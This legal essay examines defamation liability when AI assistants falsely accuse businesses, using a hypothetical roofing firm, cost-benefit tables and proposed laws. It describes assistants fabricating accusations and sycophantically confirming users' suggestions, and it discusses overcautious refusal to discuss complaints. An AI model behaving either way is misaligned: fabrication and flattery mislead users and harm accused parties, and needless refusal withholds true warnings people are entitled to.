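Anthropic's main document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), covers its general-access models but not all of its specialised ones. hugobowne, in a work also titled *Claude's Constitution*, summarises the document's honesty principles as requiring Claude to be truthful and avoid "epistemic cowardice", and quotes Anthropic as calling the risk of excessive caution "just as real to us" as the risk of harm or dishonesty. An assistant that refused to discuss any complaint about a business would fall short of the honesty principles and be excessively cautious.

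Google gives the most direct warning about errors concerning people. *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini "may provide inaccurate or inappropriate responses about people" and tells users to double-check. It also says that replies "should not be attributed to Google", but the Munich court attributed an AI Overview to Google.

Google's *Policy guidelines* acknowledge that Gemini may break Google's rules, "especially in response to challenging prompts", and mention tools for reporting content for removal. An accused party could cite the admission to show that Google foresaw the problem, and the mention of reporting tools to show that it could receive complaints. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also forbids users to generate content that violates the law, which would cover someone who knowingly requests a libel.

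### When caution protects a dishonest firm

If Halden did steal deposits, the customers it cheated would type much the same prompts. An assistant can't tell from "They took my deposit and vanished" whether the user is lying. If it refused to help with every accusation it couldn't verify, it would fail most people with new complaints, which nobody has reported yet, and whistleblowers, whose information is usually not public.

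The evidence an assistant needs can depend on what the user asks it to do. When a user asks whether other people's deposits have vanished, the assistant should have evidence before it says yes. When a user describes losing her own deposit and wants help with a complaint to the licensing board, the assistant can write down her account as her own, without vouching for it. It can ask for the date and the amount, and leave out anything she hasn't told it.

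A dishonest firm can also use notice-and-blocking to suppress true accusations. The provider may be liable if it wrongly ignores a notice but will rarely be liable for blocking a true accusation, so it has a reason to block whenever it is unsure. Volokh would make an exception for genuine disputes. If the assistant accurately reports an accusation from a credible source, he is inclined to think the provider shouldn't have to investigate. He would have providers act mainly against fabrications, such as quotations that appear nowhere online or in the training data. Real reporting about a dishonest roofer would then stay available, though a customer's unverified review might still disappear.

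### The negligence formula

American courts sometimes express reasonable care as a formula, which comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge in New York Harbor had broken loose and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand, who had also written the decision about tugboats without radios, reasoned that a precaution is due when

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so one should compare the burden with the expected loss that the precaution would prevent.

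Suppose Halden has sent the provider proof that it finishes every job. In this example, all the figures are invented. Each year, 100 homeowners ask the assistant about Halden's deposits, and it wrongly confirms the accusation to 15 of them. One in five of those 15 would otherwise have hired Halden. Halden makes $4,500 on a job, so its expected loss is 15 × 0.2 × $4,500 = $13,500 a year. A filter reduces the false confirmations to three and the loss to $2,700. Reading Halden's evidence and setting up and testing the filter take ten hours of staff time at $100 an hour. The provider should clearly add the filter, because it would spend $1,000 to prevent $10,800 of harm a year.

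Before anyone complains, the provider doesn't know which firms need protection, so it would have to check every accusation. Suppose its assistant accuses small firms of dishonesty in 10 million replies a year, and 95 per cent of the accusations are true. An automatic check costs two cents a reply and stops half of the 500,000 false accusations. Each false accusation has a 1 per cent chance of costing a firm $4,500, an expected loss of $45.

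The check also withholds some true warnings. Suppose each withheld warning has a 1 per cent chance of costing a homeowner a $6,000 deposit, an expected loss of $60. The result depends on how many true warnings the check withholds.

| | Withholds 5% of true warnings | Withholds 1% of true warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the check | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Deposits that unwarned homeowners lose | $28.5 million | $5.7 million |
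| Total burden | $28.7 million | $5.9 million |
| Losses to honest firms that the check prevents | $11.25 million | $11.25 million |
| Does the formula require the check? | No | Yes |

With these figures, the check is worthwhile if it withholds less than about 2 per cent of true warnings. The provider's own cost hardly matters, so it is better for the assistant to say it found no evidence and explain where to look than to refuse. A homeowner who then calls the licensing board may still avoid losing a deposit.

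Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and juries normally just decide whether the company was reasonably careful. The formula mainly shows what evidence each side needs. Halden would want the provider's test results, and the provider would want to show how many true complaints a safer assistant would suppress.

### A duty to act on notice

Volokh and others have proposed different rules for when a provider should pay.

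| Proposal | When the provider would be liable | Main difficulty for Halden |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to act on notice | It ignored a sufficient complaint | Harm before the complaint goes unpaid |
| Negligent design | It left out a reasonable safeguard | Halden needs experts and the provider's test results |
| Strict product liability | The assistant was defective, however careful the provider was | Constitutional limits and the rule against purely financial losses |

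Volokh bases the provider's duty to act after receiving notice partly on the existing rule for booksellers. He argues that an AI company should be at least as responsible as a bookseller because it built the program and can change it. He would also require the provider to prove that a filter is impractical, instead of letting courts assume so. A provider that takes reasonable steps to block the accusation shouldn't be liable for knowingly publishing it.

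The James Madison Institute (2025) proposes a narrower duty. It would change Section 230 so that a provider loses protection only if the accused party identifies the exact prompt and output and shows concrete harm, and the provider fails to act within a reasonable time. Many accused parties would be unable to identify the prompt, since a homeowner who tells Halden about a false reply may not remember what she typed. Requiring the exact prompt also fits assistants poorly, because a different prompt can produce the same accusation.

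### Negligent design

If a provider has to act only after it is notified, Halden can still lose customers before then. Volokh therefore also supports claims for negligent design, in which the accused party identifies a reasonable safeguard that the provider left out. He adds that courts should look at whether the company considered the risk. He found no mention of libel or reputation in OpenAI's roughly 100-page 2023 report on GPT-4, though it discussed hate speech and harassment.

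The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* also discusses serious objections to liability. It predicts that lawsuits would be expensive even for providers that win, and that juries might consider the best possible design unreasonable because it still made errors. Companies might be unable to buy insurance, and although OpenAI could pay its own losses, a new competitor might not be able to. Providers could respond by making their assistants say less about real people, even when the information is true.

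A newspaper can reduce its risk by taking extra care with private individuals, but an assistant may not reliably recognise who is a public figure. A provider trying to avoid negligence claims might therefore make its assistant more cautious about politicians too. Volokh responds that American law has generally accepted the same drawbacks in other industries, because people injured by a new product shouldn't have to bear the losses that come with innovation. He leaves open whether harm to reputation should be treated like injuries from a car crash.

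The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* considers perhaps the strongest argument for immunity, that an assistant's answer is a useful, tentative start to the user's own research. A careful reporter would treat it that way, but a homeowner comparing three price quotes may do no further research after a confident "yes" from the assistant, since that answer gives her little reason to.

### Strict product liability

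Manufacturers can be liable for a defective product even if they were careful. Nina Brown, a law professor, proposes applying product liability to defamatory chatbots because defamation law depends on a state of mind that neither the chatbot nor its developers are likely to have had. In her introduction in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, she proposes using product liability either as a separate claim or as a way to judge fault within a defamation suit.

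In a review for Jotwell, the law professor Margot Kaminski lists Brown's examples of possible defects, which include training on data full of falsehoods, favouring sensational content over accuracy, and failing to test the model or reduce hallucinations. A tendency to confirm whatever users suggest would fit the list well. Many American courts require proof of a reasonable alternative design before they call a design defective, so these examples are close to negligent design, and "strict" liability helps Halden less than the name suggests.

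A court must first accept that the assistant is a product. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025), the judge in *Garcia* did so only to the extent that the defect lay in the app's design, not in its ideas or expressions. Sycophancy is a matter of design, but it harms Halden only through the words "Yes, they do", so a court could classify the claim either way. *Garcia* has since settled, as AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* notes, so no appeals court will review that distinction in that case. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* warns that lawsuits over product design can become "de facto speech regulation" and calls for courts to set a high bar.

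Product liability law also doesn't usually compensate purely financial losses. Brown thinks she can overcome this obstacle, but Kaminski's larger doubt is constitutional. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threatening messages, the Supreme Court required proof that the speaker was at least reckless, to avoid deterring lawful speech. Kaminski sees Brown's proposal as a way around the actual malice rule and isn't sure today's Court would accept it. *Gertz* poses a similar problem for private firms.

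True strict liability could also make assistants too cautious. In the example above, the check that withholds 5 per cent of true warnings does more harm than good. But a provider that had to pay for every false accusation would install it, spending $0.2 million to avoid $11.25 million in damages. The provider could ignore the $28.5 million lost by homeowners who paid deposits because nobody warned them, since they would rarely have a claim against it.

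### Bills in Congress and the new EU directive

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal product liability claim for AI. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", which would remove two of the obstacles to Brown's approach. It covers negligent design, strict liability for unreasonably dangerous defects, and foreseeable misuse. A business that only deploys an assistant would mostly escape liability unless it substantially modified or deliberately misused the product, or the developer couldn't pay.

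The bill would also ban contract terms that take away a claimant's choice of court or unreasonably limit liability. That would probably defeat an arbitration clause like the one Microsoft used against Battle. But Halden might not be able to use the new claim. The bill's definition of a claimant includes companies, but its section on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals. Halden's owner could sue over her own reputation, but the firm might have to persuade an attorney general to act.

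Senator Marsha Blackburn, whom Google's Gemma had falsely accused, released a nearly 300-page discussion draft in March 2026 with similar liability rules. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft also covers reputational injury and would repeal Section 230 after two years. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026. Even if Congress passed one, the First Amendment would limit what a court could award for false speech.

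The European Union has updated its strict liability rules for products, but they still don't cover harm to reputation. The 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. Only human beings can claim compensation, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. According to the directive's introduction, purely financial loss doesn't trigger liability by itself.

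Halden would therefore get nothing under the directive. Its owner might have an argument if a false accusation made her ill, though she would have to show that the assistant was defective. The directive leaves other claims under national law in place, including those the Munich publishers relied on.

### Court orders against reworded accusations

An order that stops the accusation may help Halden more than damages would, but only if it also covers new wording. German courts read such orders as also forbidding statements with the same essential content. If a court banned "Halden takes deposits and vanishes", the provider could expect a fine if its assistant later said "Halden pockets the down payment and never shows up". Halden would need a new order to stop an accusation about faulty shingles.

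In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), a case about insults against an Austrian politician, the EU's highest court held that national courts may order a company that only hosts other people's posts to remove statements equivalent to ones already found unlawful. The order must be specific enough that the host can identify those statements without making its own legal assessment. A provider that composes the statements itself has a weaker case for leniency than a host does.

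American courts are more reluctant, because an order against future speech may also stop lawful speech. California's highest court accepted in *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007) that a judge may forbid someone to repeat statements found defamatory at trial. Texas's highest court disagreed in *Kinney v. Barnes* (2014), allowing an order to delete a defamatory post from a website but not a ban on repeating the accusation. Halden would therefore have almost no remedy of this kind in Texas, because an assistant has no single post to delete.

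### Retractions and the duty to limit losses

Many American states encourage publishers to correct mistakes by limiting damages if the plaintiff never asked for a correction. Some of these laws cover only the press. In California, a plaintiff suing a newspaper or broadcaster can recover only specific financial losses unless they demanded a correction within 20 days of learning about the statement. An AI provider would struggle to qualify as a news publication. Texas has a broader law that applies to anyone who publishes. Plaintiffs there lose punitive damages if they wait more than 90 days to ask for a correction.

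It isn't obvious how a provider should retract a private reply. Texas law calls for a correction to appear in the same way as the original or to reach roughly the same audience, so a notice on the provider's website probably wouldn't be enough. The provider could search its records for conversations about Halden and place a correction in each one. The credit agency in *Greenmoss* similarly sent a correction to the five subscribers who had received its false report. Users might dislike the provider searching their chats, but an automatic correction wouldn't reveal their names to Halden.

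Asking promptly for a correction also protects the accused party's compensation. American courts don't award damages for losses a plaintiff could have avoided with reasonable effort, and German law reduces damages on similar grounds. Suppose the accusation costs Halden $4,500 a month. The firm learns of it on 1 March but doesn't tell the provider until 1 September, and the provider takes a month to block it. Halden has lost $31,500 by then, but the provider can argue that a prompt complaint would have prevented $27,000 of it.

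Halden only has to make a reasonable effort. It should report the accusation through the provider's form, keep a copy and answer customers who ask about it, but it doesn't have to buy advertising it can't afford or test the assistant every day. The provider also has to show that an earlier complaint would have worked, which is difficult if it ignored other firms' complaints or its filters kept letting accusations through.
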